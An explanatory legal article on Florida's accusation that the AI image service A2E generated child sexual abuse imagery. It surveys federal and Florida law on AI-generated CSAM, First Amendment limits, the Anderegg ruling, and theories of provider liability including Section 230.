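# Florida's accusation that the AI firm A2E generated child sexual abuse imagery

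## The accusation and the company's answer

A2E uses a generative AI model to make pictures that users request. In the autumn of 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, accused A2E of generating sexually explicit pictures of children. The company replied that it had been cooperating with law enforcement. No court finding on the allegation has appeared.

Many statutes and headlines still use the term "child pornography". Child-protection bodies mostly prefer "child sexual abuse material", or CSAM, because the older term makes a record of abuse sound like a branch of ordinary pornography. CSAM means sexual imagery of a person under 18. AI-generated CSAM is CSAM made or altered with a generative AI model. It includes both altered photographs of real children and pictures of children who do not exist, and the law sometimes treats the two differently.

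### What Uthmeier alleged and what A2E replied

The main published account is by Jay Waagmeester, a reporter for the non-profit news site Florida Phoenix. Orlando Weekly ran it on 2 November 2026. *AI company accused of generating child porn* (Waagmeester, 2026) describes A2E as software that generates images. According to the article's one-line summary, Uthmeier claims that A2E is generating sexually explicit pictures of children. Because the summary is a journalist's or an editor's paraphrase, its present tense is weak evidence that Uthmeier alleged a continuing practice rather than a single lapse.

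Uthmeier made the accusation by 2 November, but the headline and summary do not give the exact date or place. They do not describe his evidence either. Detectives may have found images on a suspect's device and traced them to the service, which would show that at least one user had obtained such images from A2E at some time. Investigators may have tested the service themselves, which would show what it produced on the day of the test, under conditions that the company could ask to see. Or the office may have been passing on a complaint that it had not yet checked. These would be very different cases against the company, and it is unclear which, if any, Uthmeier has.

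Only a fragment of A2E's answer is public. According to Waagmeester's headline, the company claims that it has been "cooperating with law enforcement" in Florida. The tense suggests that A2E had some contact with the authorities before it made the statement. The words "in Florida" are outside the quotation marks, so they may be the headline writer's, and the agency could be Uthmeier's own office, another state body, a local police force or a federal one. "Cooperating" can mean anything from answering a legal demand to volunteering records.

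The fragment contains neither a denial nor an admission. A company might stress its cooperation whether it believed the accusation was false or knew that some of its users had made illegal images. It is not clear from the headline whether A2E's full statement went further.

It is also unclear whether the state has taken any formal step against the company. Waagmeester's headline and summary mention no subpoena (a legal order to hand over documents or testify), search, lawsuit or criminal charge, and no official release or court filing that names A2E has turned up. This is some evidence that the state had taken no such step, because Uthmeier's office tends to publicise them. The Florida Attorney General's *News Releases* page for August and September 2025 includes announcements of a subpoena to the company Lorex in a data-privacy inquiry, a criminal subpoena to an employer, and complaints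 against pornography websites over the state's age-verification law. The evidence is not strong, though, because investigators often keep a live inquiry quiet, and the company's talk of cooperation would fit one.

### Uthmeier and his office

Governor Ron DeSantis appointed Uthmeier, a fellow Republican, attorney general in February 2025. The accusation against A2E became news the day before Uthmeier first faced voters in that post. On 3 November 2026, he won a full term by beating the Democrat Jose Javier Rodriguez, as Law360 reported in *Fla. AG Uthmeier Defeats Rodriguez To Win Full Term*.

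The timing of the accusation invites suspicion, as does the way Uthmeier uses his office. In *Florida attorney general keeps seat he was appointed to, despite scandal*, Payne (2026) portrayed him as an aggressive culture warrior who likes moves that attract attention, citing his clashes with the National Football League and Planned Parenthood. Accusing an obscure AI company over child abuse imagery carries no political risk for a candidate. None of this bears on whether the accusation is true, however, and Uthmeier's interest in the subject predates the last week of the campaign. The Florida Attorney General's Office had earlier named children's safety as his top priority and counted more than 1,200 arrests of "child predators" since his appointment.

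AI had been one of Attorney General James Uthmeier's targets for months. In April 2026 his office opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. It has also brought a civil suit against the company, announced in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. On 8 September, eight weeks before the report on A2E, he appeared in Tampa with Mark Glass, the head of the Florida Department of Law Enforcement, to propose criminal penalties for corporations whose chatbots engage in crimes. His concerns included CSAM, violent crime, scams and harmful medical advice, according to FOX 13 News' *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes* (2026). It is uncertain whether the proposed legislation's wording would cover a service that only makes pictures.

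The attorney general's office does both civil and criminal work. Its Consumer Protection department deals with unfair treatment of customers, and its Office of Statewide Prosecution brings criminal cases that cross county lines. Locally elected prosecutors, called state attorneys in Florida, handle most other crimes. Uthmeier cannot simply take over their cases, which may be why he demanded in a September 2025 release that the state attorney in the Ninth Judicial Circuit prosecute child predators. A Florida attorney general can therefore accuse a company of a crime without his office or any other prosecutor charging it.

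Florida has an offence that covers AI-generated CSAM, and the examples the attorney general's office gave in the spring of 2026 were cases against individuals. In the announcement of its OpenAI inquiry, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, the office cited a man sentenced to 135 years in prison for possessing CSAM, some of it AI-generated, and another defendant who then faced 100 charges, 46 of them for AI-generated CSAM. The accusation against A2E instead targets the company that allegedly generated the images.

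### How a hosted image generator works

An image generator runs on a model, which is essentially a very large file of numbers called weights. A developer sets the weights through training, in which software shows the model many pictures, usually with descriptions, and gradually adjusts the weights until the model does its task well. In a diffusion model, a common design, the task is to remove noise. The software adds random specks to a training picture, the model estimates what was added, and the software corrects the weights based on the error. After enough training, the model can start with pure noise and remove it in steps, each guided by the user's written description, until a picture remains.

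A user can often upload a photograph as well, and the result may keep the likeness of the person in it. A generator can therefore produce a false picture of a real person, whereas a written description alone will usually produce someone who does not exist.

In both cases the software computes a new picture, generally within seconds or minutes, rather than retrieving a stored one. No employee draws the picture or has to look at it. The verb "generate" is therefore ambiguous in an accusation. "A2E generated the image" may mean that a customer asked for it and the company's system produced it, or that the system returned something sexual when the customer had asked for something innocent. It could even mean that the company's staff made the image themselves, though nothing in Waagmeester's headline or summary suggests that.

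"Hosted" means that the model runs on the company's computers, not the user's. A web page or app sends the request to a server, which runs the model and sends back the finished file. Every request and picture therefore passes through machines the company controls, and the company can inspect, refuse or record them if it chooses to build the tools to do so. When a person downloads a model and runs it at home, no company handles the requests or pictures.

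Up to three parties are involved in producing an image. The user requests the image or uploads a photo for the service to alter. The provider, such as A2E, offers the service to the public. The model developer trained the model and may be a separate company that does not know about the request.

It is common in the AI industry for one company to provide a model that another developed. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers models from many other firms through a service called Bedrock, each with its own legal terms. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* states that Anthropic is the seller of the Anthropic models there, and that customers who use them accept Anthropic's agreement. For several of the Qwen models, which the Chinese company Alibaba makes, the page links to a licence. Responsibility on Bedrock therefore depends partly on contracts between companies, which an outsider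 cannot see from the finished output.

A fourth party, the owner of an app, can also be involved. Many providers sell access through an API, which lets one company's software send requests to another's. A person may then use an app without knowing whose servers make the pictures, and the provider may know the app's owner but not the person.

Uthmeier's September proposal would apply to companies with "practical control" over a system's design, training, deployment and safety settings, according to WUWF's *AG Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026). This single rule is an awkward fit for companies with different roles. One company may control all four, but when a provider runs another company's model, the developer controlled the training, the provider controls the deployment, and each may control some of the safety settings. An accusation that names only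 the provider leaves unclear which of these controls allegedly failed.

### Which company is A2E?

A2E's legal name, location and rules about images of minors remain unclear. A subpoena or lawsuit has to name a legal person, and a company with no office or staff in Florida is harder for the state to pursue. A published ban on sexual images of minors would not prove that A2E enforced it, but the lack of any ban would count seriously against the company.

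A service called A2E.ai makes images and videos, but no public source confirms that it is the company Uthmeier meant. The shared name and similar product make it a natural candidate. However, short names are easy to duplicate, and the accusation is too grave to identify the company from a likely match alone.

A2E.ai's published descriptions of itself are therefore background at most. Its launch text on Product Hunt's *A2E.ai* page, on a site where makers present new software, says the name means "Avatars to Everyone". The product at that stage was an API for cloned voices and talking avatars, which are animated figures whose lips move in time with speech. The text is aimed at developers who would build these into their own apps for translation, teaching or marketing. It says rival platforms reject customers' material without clear reasons, and it offers a service without such censorship.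 G2's *A2E Free and Uncensored AI Videos*, a listing that appears to be later, describes a wider range of features, including making images from text. It attributes the results to other firms' models, whereas the launch text refers to the company's own lip-sync and voice models. If both descriptions are accurate, A2E.ai is a model developer for some of its features and only a provider for others.

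The word "uncensored" is weak evidence. Sellers of AI tools use it for services that allow lawful nudity, violence or political satire, and for those that merely reject fewer uploads by mistake. A provider can do all of these things and still forbid sexual images of children. Neither listing mentions any rule on minors or gives a legal name or place of business.

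## When an AI-made image is illegal

Whether an AI-made sexual image of a child is illegal depends largely on whether the child is real. If so, making, sharing or keeping the image is a serious federal crime. If the child is invented, making or sharing the image is usually still a crime, but the Constitution may protect a person who only keeps it at home.

### The federal definitions

Section 2256(8) of the federal criminal code defines "child pornography" as a visual depiction of sexually explicit conduct that meets at least one of three conditions:

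- A real minor took part in the conduct when someone made the image.
- The image is a digital or computer-generated one that an ordinary viewer could not distinguish from an image of a real minor. Drawings, cartoons and paintings do not count.
- Someone created or altered the image so that an identifiable minor appears to take part. Viewers must be able to recognise the child as a real person, but prosecutors do not have to prove the child's name.

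The condition about indistinguishable images seems to cover much of what modern generators can produce, but a defendant can escape conviction by proving that no real minor was used to make the image. A bill in Congress would abolish this defence, but it was still in committee in July 2026, according to *Synthetic Abuse, Real Consequences* (2026), an overview by the National Association of Attorneys General.

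The relevant federal law for images of wholly invented children is section 1466A, an obscenity offence that Congress created in 2003. It covers any kind of visual depiction that is obscene and shows a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct, even if the minor does not exist. Under the Supreme Court's test in Miller v. California (1973), material is obscene only if it meets three conditions: the average person, applying community standards, would find that the work as a whole appeals to a prurient interest in sex; the work depicts sexual conduct in a patently offensive way; and the work as a whole lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

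Section 1466A does not require realism either. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, defence lawyers Hall and Carpenter (2026) asked the Supreme Court to review a client's conviction under the section for a hand-drawn cartoon. It is unclear what the Court did with the petition.

A conviction under section 1466A has fewer lasting consequences than one under the child pornography statutes. The ENFORCE Act, which the Senate passed in December 2025, would apply the same rules to both on sex-offender registration, pretrial detention and supervision after prison. The National Association of Attorneys General noted in August 2026 that the House had not acted on it.

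The Take It Down Act, in force since May 2025, makes it a crime to share, or threaten to share, intimate images of real people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Platforms must remove such an image within 48 hours of a victim's verified request. According to *They created AI nudes that got millions of views online* (Offenhartz, 2026), the first conviction came in April 2026, when an Ohio man pleaded guilty to using AI to generate CSAM. Federal agents arrested two men the next month over images of celebrities and other women, and the men faced up to two years in prison. The Act applies only to images of real people, so it does not cover images of invented children.

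### Florida's offence and HB 1159

Florida's main definition of child pornography, in the Florida Senate's *Sexual performance by a child; child pornography; penalties* (2024), covers any image of a minor engaged in sexual conduct. It also covers any image created or altered to portray an identifiable minor in such conduct, including altered photographs of real children.

The Florida Legislature added an offence for invented children in 2024. This is section 827.072 of the state's statutes, which the Florida Senate's *Generated child pornography* (2025) sets out in full. Prosecutors have to prove that:

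- someone created or altered the image by computer or similar means;
- it portrays a fictitious person engaged in sexual conduct;
- a reasonable person would regard that fictitious person as a real person under 18; and
- the defendant either created the image intentionally, or possessed, controlled or intentionally viewed it while knowing what it included.

Possessing each image is a separate offence, so the counts add up quickly. An exception for law-enforcement investigations covers possessing and viewing the material, but not creating it. Prosecutors do not have to show that an image is obscene, which makes the Florida offence easier to prove than the federal one, but also easier to challenge under the First Amendment.

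In March 2026 the legislature passed HB 1159, a bill on sexual offences, without a single vote against it. Governor DeSantis approved it on 31 March and it took effect on 1 July, according to the bill history in the Florida Senate's *CS/CS/HB 1159* (2026). It replaced the term "child pornography" with "child sexual abuse material" throughout the statutes. The Florida Senate's *2026 Summary of Legislation Passed* (2026) notes that the new term changed neither the definition nor the elements of any offence. The penalties did change:

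| Act involving generated material | Before 1 July 2026 | From 1 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Creating it intentionally | Third-degree felony, up to 5 years in prison | Second-degree felony, up to 15 years |
| Transmitting it to another person | No separate offence in section 827.072 | Second-degree felony, up to 15 years |
| Possessing or intentionally viewing it | Third-degree felony, up to 5 years | Apparently the same |

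A second-degree felony can also bring a fine of up to $10,000, according to the Florida Senate's (2026) analysis of a companion bill. The entry on possession is an inference. The title of the Florida House of Representatives' *CS/CS/HB 1159* (2026) mentions a higher penalty for possessing CSAM, but lists it before the changes to section 827.072. The Senate's summary includes no such increase for generated material.

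The new transmission offence needs less proof of a guilty mind than the older ones. According to the Florida Senate's summary, it covers people who knew or reasonably should have known what they were sending, so carelessness might be enough. HB 1159 also protects people who in good faith give the police a link or login details to report suspected CSAM or cooperate with an investigation.

Christopher King, a Gainesville police sergeant, told The Alligator's *A new Florida law makes the creation of AI-generated sexual material* (2026) that the new law, HB 1159, made it easier to bring charges because police do not have to find a real child. Section 827.072 had covered fictitious people since 2024, however, so HB 1159 mainly lengthened sentences. By July 2026, at least 30 states had amended their statutes to cover AI-generated CSAM, according to the National Association of Attorneys General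 overview.

Another Florida law, in force since October 2025, makes it illegal to use AI to produce sexual images of a person without their permission. It covers adults and minors, and victims can sue, as reported in WGCU's *Sweeping new Florida law targets using AI to ‘nudify’ people in photographs* (2025).

### Why the Constitution protects some images

Legislators cannot simply ban every sexual image of an invented child, because the First Amendment protects most speech, including pictures. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, went through the main Supreme Court cases in an August 2026 ruling, which Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) reproduces. The argument runs roughly as follows:

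1. The First Amendment does not protect obscenity. It does protect sexual speech that is not obscene, unless some other exception applies.
2. Images of real children are such an exception. In New York v. Ferber (1982), the Supreme Court allowed states to ban their sale whether or not they are obscene. The images are a permanent record of abuse, their circulation adds to the child's suffering, and the money from sales encourages more abuse. The Court thought that any value they had was tiny.
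3. These reasons assume that there is a child. In Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition (2002), the Court struck down a 1996 federal ban on images that merely appear to show a minor. If no child took part, the image records no abuse and its circulation hurts no victim. The First Amendment therefore protects the image unless it is obscene.
4. The government may not punish a person just for having obscene material at home. The Court held this in Stanley v. Georgia (1969), a case about films that the police had found in a man's house.
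5. The Court made an exception for images of real children in Osborne v. Ohio (1990), because a ban on possession shrinks the market for abuse. This reason, too, depends on a real child.

If all five steps are right, the government can punish people for making or distributing an obscene image of an invented child, but not for keeping one at home. If the image is not obscene, the government cannot punish any of these acts.

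Florida's section 827.072 is narrower than the 1996 federal ban because it excludes cartoons, which a reasonable person would not mistake for a real child. But like the federal ban, which was struck down for this reason, it covers images that involve no child without requiring prosecutors to prove obscenity. Juries would probably find most realistic images of this kind obscene, but section 827.072 does not require them to decide that, which gives a defendant a good ground of appeal. It is unclear whether any Florida court has ruled on the point.

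### United States v. Anderegg

The Seventh Circuit's case tested the argument on AI-generated images. In October 2023 Meta, Instagram's parent company, reported to the CyberTipline that a user had sent what looked like AI-generated CSAM to a minor's account. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline, which takes reports of suspected child sexual exploitation. Federal prosecutors in Wisconsin then charged the alleged sender, Steven Anderegg, under section 1466A with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images of minors, and with transferring them to a minor under 16. Judge Lee (2026) notes in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* that the prosecutors conceded the images showed no actual child.

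In February 2025 the trial judge dismissed the possession charge and kept the other three. The government appealed, and on 25 August 2026 the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal. The ruling applies only to a person who has obscene images of invented children in his own home, and section 1466A remains in force in other situations.

The government first argued that Stanley did not apply because Anderegg's computer and software had crossed state lines, which brought the case within Congress's power over commerce. The judges replied that the films in Stanley had almost certainly crossed state lines too, and that the charge still punished a man for what he kept at home. The government also argued that Stanley protects only obscene material about adults. The judges disagreed because Stanley had rested on the privacy of the home rather than on what the films showed.

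It then gave four reasons for treating synthetic images like real ones. Offenders could use them to groom children. Viewing them could make abuse seem normal. Banning them would help shrink the market for real CSAM. Realistic fakes also make it harder to prove that a real image is real. The Supreme Court had rejected essentially the same arguments in 2002, so the Seventh Circuit considered itself bound, though the judges admitted misgivings.

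The 2002 decision had left room for the government to show a much stronger link between synthetic images and actual abuse. The judges thought the government had merely repeated its old case. They looked at some research themselves and found it inconclusive. A 2021 study by the US Sentencing Commission, which advises on federal sentences, found that 43.9% of possession offenders had engaged in aggravating conduct before or alongside the offence. But the commission had reported in 2012 that, according to most research, viewing CSAM does not by itself seem to cause people to commit sex offences. Both reports predate modern image generators, so they are weak evidence about the effects of synthetic images.

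The three remaining charges can go ahead. There is no known petition to the Supreme Court or request for a rehearing on the possession charge. The usual 90 days for a petition ended on 23 November 2026, but the government may have obtained an extension. *7th Circuit affirms First Amendment bars criminal count* (2026), a post on the legal blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, called the case likely to reach the Supreme Court. On 10 November, the legal scholar Calvert (2026) argued in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must* that the ruling shows why the Court needs to clarify the law.

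Florida is outside the Seventh Circuit, so its courts may treat the ruling as persuasive but need not follow it. One federal judge in southern Florida had already accepted the trial court's reasoning. The defendant in United States v. Yener relied on it in January 2026 to challenge a possession charge under section 1466A. The judge agreed that Stanley protects possession at home, but refused to dismiss the charge because agents had found the material outside the home, on a phone the defendant was carrying in a diner and in a storage unit.

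### Three replies to the 2002 decision

Critics have three main reasons for thinking that AI has weakened the case for protecting synthetic images.

**Some models were trained on images of real abuse.** Judge Lee wrote a separate opinion in Anderegg, which Judge Kolar joined, asking the Supreme Court for guidance. In the text that Law.co reproduces, he cites research that found hundreds of CSAM images in a major dataset for training image generators. If developers or users want real CSAM to train on, demand for synthetic images could increase demand for real ones. Osborne allowed states to ban possession for this kind of reason.

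This would be a real difference from 2002, but the judges had too little evidence to assess it. The argument also seems much stronger against people who deliberately train a model on abuse images than against a developer who accidentally collected some among billions of others, since accidental collection creates little demand. Texas has made it a felony to use an image of a child with the intent of training a model to produce CSAM.

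**The images can hurt real victims again.** *Ferber* relied partly on the harm that circulating an image does to the child. An AI-altered picture can do similar harm even if nobody abused the child to make it. The National Association of Attorneys General describes a New Jersey lawsuit in which a 16-year-old girl alleges that classmates used AI to turn photographs of her at 14 into CSAM. She says she cannot find out how far the images have spread.

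This is a convincing reason to ban altered images of real children, which the law already does, but the same reason does not apply to images of children who don't exist. The two kinds of image are hard to tell apart because models learn from photographs of real people, and it is an open question whether a supposedly invented child could be identifiable as a real one.

**Realistic fakes hinder investigations.** Investigators may spend time looking for a child who does not exist, and defendants can claim that a real image is synthetic. Some offenders may edit real images to make them look computer-generated. In 2002, the Supreme Court answered that the government may not suppress lawful speech to suppress unlawful speech. Justice Thomas agreed with the result but warned that a narrow ban might be justified if better technology one day made the laws against real CSAM impossible to enforce.

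This is probably the best of the three replies, because it fits the facts of 2026 much better than those of 2002. It also weakens one of the Court's arguments. The Court doubted that banning synthetic images would shrink the market for real ones, since few pornographers would risk prosecution for abusing children if fakes sold just as well. That reasoning depends on real images being much riskier to deal in, and the difference in risk is smaller if a real image can pass for a fake.

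### Four cases

**An altered photograph of a real child** is the clearest case. It meets the federal definition if the child is identifiable, and it also meets Florida's main definition. Prosecutors do not need to prove obscenity. In September 2026 a Utah man received 60 months in prison after police found digitally altered CSAM on his phone, according to the US Department of Justice's *Washington County Man Sentenced to Five Years' Imprisonment* (2026). The Supreme Court has not squarely decided whether the First Amendment protects such images. It did not decide the question in 2002, but remarked that these images involve the interests of real children and are closer to the material in *Ferber*.

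Producing or distributing an image of a wholly synthetic child is a federal crime if the image is obscene. Under section 827.072 of Florida law, the image must be realistic but need not be obscene. A crude cartoon could therefore break federal law but not section 827.072, while a realistic image that is not obscene could break section 827.072 but not federal law. Florida's position on the second kind of image conflicts most with the 2002 decision.

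An unaltered sexual photograph of a real adult is not CSAM, however young the person looks. If prosecutors mistake the adult for a minor, the defendant can prove the person's age. An invented person has no age to prove, so Florida's test is how old a reasonable person would think the figure was. A user who asked the service for an adult could therefore still get an illegal image. He could argue that he did not intend to create one, and a face of borderline age would leave much room for doubt.

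**Private possession.** Possessing CSAM that shows a real child is a crime even at home. Stanley probably protects a person who keeps an obscene image of an invented child at home, at least in the three states of the Seventh Circuit. Florida's ban on possessing generated CSAM has no exception for the home, so a defendant there would have to raise the constitutional argument. If the image came from a hosted service, copies may also remain on the company's servers, and judging by Yener, a court might well decide that those copies are outside the home.

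### How Florida charges users

The most detailed public example is a 100-charge case from Seminole County, north of Orlando, which Uthmeier's office cited when it announced its OpenAI inquiry. On 27 January 2026 the Florida Department of Law Enforcement received a tip from NCMEC that someone had been asking an AI system to create CSAM. Investigators traced the internet address to a 37-year-old man in Sanford and searched his home on 9 March. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Announces One Hundred Criminal Charges for Predator Arrested*, from the Florida Attorney General's Office, lists 53 counts of possessing CSAM, 46 of possessing AI-generated CSAM and one of possessing a child-like sex doll. The charges are not findings of guilt. The Office of Statewide Prosecution is handling the case.

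The office put the maximum sentence at 1,026 years. It gave no breakdown, but 15 years for each CSAM count, five for each AI-generated image and one for the doll add up to exactly that total. If the office calculated it that way, the maximum penalty for an AI-generated image was a third of that for other CSAM.

The tip was about creating images, but all 100 counts are for possession. A likely reason is that possession is easier to prove. The files were on the man's devices, whereas a creation charge requires proof that he intentionally made each one. Creation also carried no higher penalty than possession at the time. Since 1 July, it has carried up to three times as much, so prosecutors now have more reason to charge it.

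Other Florida cases also involve both real and AI-generated material. In 2025 a Lake County man received a ten-year sentence after pleading guilty to possessing both CSAM and AI-generated CSAM, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office. That case also began with an NCMEC tip. In July 2026 Alachua County sheriff's deputies arrested a university doctor for possessing CSAM and added charges after finding AI-generated files, The Alligator reported. The charges involving real children in such cases would stand even if a court threw out the rest. A case against someone who had only synthetic images, and only at home, would test section 827.072 much more directly.

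### Which category the A2E allegation falls in

Waagmeester's headline and summary do not indicate whether the children in the alleged pictures are real. If users uploaded photographs of real children for A2E to alter, the constitutional objections would be weak. If the children are invented, prosecutors would probably have to rely on section 827.072 or the federal obscenity offence, and A2E could challenge the Florida section as too broad.

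Stanley would be little help to the company either way, since it protects people in their homes, and a hosted service makes images for other people and sends them out. For images from before 1 July 2026, the lower penalty for creation would apply and the new transmission offence would not. All of this assumes that the law would treat A2E, rather than its users, as the creator of the images.

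## Who is held to have made the image

Section 827.072 punishes anyone who intentionally creates a generated image of a minor. When a user types a request and a company's server computes the picture, the user, the company, or both could be the creator. The Florida cases described above all target users. A prosecutor could also argue that the company made the image itself or knowingly helped the user make it. A victim could sue the company for carelessly supplying a dangerous service. Uthmeier has reportedly claimed that A2E is "generating" the images, which implies that the company is the maker. This is probably the hardest of the three claims to prove in a criminal court.

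### The provider as maker

To convict the company of Florida's offence, a prosecutor would have to prove that it intentionally created the image. The federal obscenity offence, section 1466A, requires proof that it knowingly produced the image.

The act is the easier part to attribute to the provider. The user supplies a few words or a photograph, and the provider's system generates every pixel of the result. If a human illustrator took the same order, people would say the illustrator drew the picture.

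The company could answer that it is more like the owner of a self-service photocopier, where the customer who presses the button makes the copy. A federal appeals court in New York reasoned this way in a 2008 copyright case, Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings, when it decided that a cable company's customers, not the company, made the recordings they stored on its computers. But unlike a recorder, which copies something that already exists, an image generator composes a new picture. That seems a real difference, and a court could reasonably find that the user and the provider both made the image.

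Intent is much harder to prove, because usually nobody at the company decides to make a particular picture or even knows that it exists. A company can deliberately run a general-purpose generator without intending to make an illegal image. Prosecutors would have a better case if the company had tuned its service for such material, advertised it for that use, or kept it running when more illegal images were practically certain to follow. Nothing public shows that A2E did any of these things.

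Florida's new transmission offence may fit a provider better, because a hosted service sends every picture to the user and carelessness might be enough for a conviction. The company could argue that legislators meant to cover people who pass files around, not a server that returns a file to the person who requested it. No ruling on this point has turned up.

### The provider as knowing helper

Under both federal and Florida law, a person who helps someone else commit a crime can be guilty of the crime itself. To convict the provider this way, the prosecutor has to prove that the user committed the offence and that the provider assisted, knew about the crime, and meant to help it succeed. Assistance is easy to show, since there would be no picture without the server, so the dispute would be about knowledge and intent.

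Knowing in general that some users break the law is probably not enough to make a provider liable. In Twitter v. Taamneh (2023), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected a civil claim that social media companies had aided a terrorist attack by failing to remove Islamic State's accounts. The companies allegedly knew that the group used their services but treated it like any other user, and the Court required conscious and culpable participation in the wrong. A provider could make the same argument about an abuser who uses the same image tool as everyone else.

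The prosecution's best reply may come from Direct Sales v. United States (1943). A mail-order company had sold a small-town doctor far more morphine than his patients could need, after federal officials warned it that dishonest doctors were using it as a supplier. The Supreme Court upheld the company's conspiracy conviction because a jury could infer from the quantities, the dangerous product and the sales methods that the company meant to promote the doctor's illegal trade. An image provider that keeps serving an account after specific warnings looks more like the morphine seller than like Twitter, and unlike a social network, it makes the illegal product itself.

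### How a company can know something

A corporation has no mind, so courts attribute its employees' knowledge to it. Under the federal rule, a company is criminally liable for what an employee, even a junior one, does within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. If a support worker reads a complaint that a particular account is making CSAM, a federal court would probably find that the company knew, even if the worker told nobody. Some states hold a company criminally liable only if a senior manager was involved.

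Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, a defendant also counts as knowing a fact if they believe it is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it.

These rules assume that some person knew or suspected something. But an image service's logs may contain a request whose purpose is obvious, even though no employee has read it. Richard Seeborg, a federal judge in California, touched on this problem in Bouck v. Meta in March 2026. The plaintiffs had lost money in a stock scam and alleged that the scammers had made Facebook ads with Meta's generative AI tools. According to Eric Goldman's blog post *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), the judge thought that "even a cursory look" would have raised suspicion. Meta replied that software had reviewed the ads. The judge was not persuaded, because Meta had chosen to let software do the first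 check and could not then plead ignorance.

Goldman, a law professor, found this superficial. The judge did not explain when a machine's processing amounts to a company's knowledge, or why automated review should count as wilful blindness when so much screening now happens without people. The criticism is fair. Treating everything on a server as company knowledge would make the requirement nearly meaningless, because a provider with millions of users would "know" about nearly every crime in its logs. But if nothing on a server counted, a provider could stay innocent by making sure that nobody looked. A more workable test might be whether someone at the company had a specific reason to look, such as a complaint or an automated alert, and chose not to.

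Civil law can reverse which of the two theories is harder to prove. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at the firm Katten, discuss what Bouck could mean for false-advertising claims. A plaintiff suing a platform as a helper would probably need to show that it knew more than a routine review of the ads would reveal, while one suing it as the creator would only need to show that its tool generated the ad. In a criminal case about CSAM, a prosecutor using the creator theory still has to prove a guilty mind.

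### The provider as negligent supplier

In a negligence claim, the plaintiff has to show that the company owed a duty of reasonable care, that it fell short, and that this caused the harm. The company need not have known of the danger if a sensible company would have foreseen it. Ordinary carelessness is rarely a crime, so negligence is mainly a theory for victims seeking damages.

Several victims are already suing xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok and is now called SpaceXAI. Three Tennessee teenagers filed a class action in March 2026. Their lawyers at Lieff Cabraser (2026) accuse xAI of refusing to adopt the industry's standard measures against CSAM and of profiting from the generator, partly by licensing it to other companies' apps. The plaintiffs in another class action allege that xAI, unlike Google and OpenAI, did not filter sexual and abusive content out of its training data (Bloomberg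 Government, *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*). The complaints allege both careless and knowing conduct, and the courts have not yet decided whether the allegations are true.

A provider's natural defence is that the user's crime caused the harm. Courts often accept that someone else's deliberate crime breaks the chain of causation, but usually not when the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. A provider that lets strangers upload photographs of other people without any checks would struggle to argue that the abuse of a child's photograph was unforeseeable.

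The company could also argue that it had no duty to control strangers. Meta made a similar argument in Bouck, but the judge let the negligence claim proceed because Meta had allegedly done more than fail to act against the scammers. However, the judge rejected a claim that Meta's published rules against scams were a binding promise to stop them. By the same reasoning, a provider's published ban on sexual images of minors would bind its users but would not by itself give a victim a contract claim.

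Negligence has a gap of its own. It requires an injured person, and a picture of a wholly invented child usually has none.

### Whether Section 230 protects the provider

Section 230 is the US law that protects online services from most liability for content that others supply. Under it, courts may not treat a service as the publisher or speaker of information provided by "another information content provider". A social network can therefore invoke Section 230 against most claims over an illegal picture that a user uploads.

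Section 230's protection depends on who counts as the content provider. According to *Section 230 After ‘@Grok Is This True?’* (Villanueva, 2026), the statutory definition includes anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. A company can be a content provider for some material on its site and only a host for the rest. In the Roommates.com case, a federal appeals court denied protection for a housing site's compulsory questions, which pushed users into discriminatory answers, but kept it for an open comments box, a neutral tool where users could write what they liked.

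Section 230 seems not to protect the provider of an image generator, because the picture did not exist until the provider's system made it. Judge Seeborg used this reasoning in Bouck. Although the scammers had supplied the idea for the ads, he said of the text Meta's tool wrote, "that language is still the creation of Meta". On the same day he dismissed a companion case, Suddeth v. Meta, in which the plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread the scammers' ads. He thought Section 230 protects a company that amplifies a user's content, but not one that helps write it.

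One of the two main arguments on the other side is that a model only rearranges material that other people made. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh, cited in the Daily Journal, answers that all human speech rearranges words and patterns people have come across before, and that this does not excuse anyone from libel.

The better argument is that a generator that responds to any request resembles the open comments box, and that a user who asks for an illegal picture is the one who makes the result illegal. Collin Walke, a data-privacy lawyer, told Fortune (2025) that courts would probably extend Section 230 as far as they could, and that some had already excused companies whose algorithms were "content neutral". But the user of an image generator types only a request, not the finished content that someone types into a comments box. If a user uploads an innocent photograph of a child, the sexual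 part comes from the provider's system. And if the user asked for something innocent and the system still produced an illegal image, the provider could not blame the request.

The rulings so far favour plaintiffs, but they are limited. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) describes courts as increasingly reluctant to apply Section 230 when AI tools allegedly contributed to unlawful content, at least early in a case. Bouck was such an early ruling, in which the judge assumed that the allegations were true. He later dismissed the case, in June 2026, because federal securities law barred it, a ground unrelated to CSAM. Another judge used the same ground in two related cases in July. The Tennessee teenagers' suit could be a more direct test of Section 230, as Miller (2026) noted in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could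 test limits* when they filed it. No ruling on Section 230 in that case has turned up.

Section 230 does not restrict federal criminal law, including the obscenity and child-exploitation offences it specifically mentions. Federal prosecutors could therefore charge a provider without showing that it created anything, as long as they could prove the offence. Uthmeier cannot use this exception because a state attorney general does not bring federal charges.

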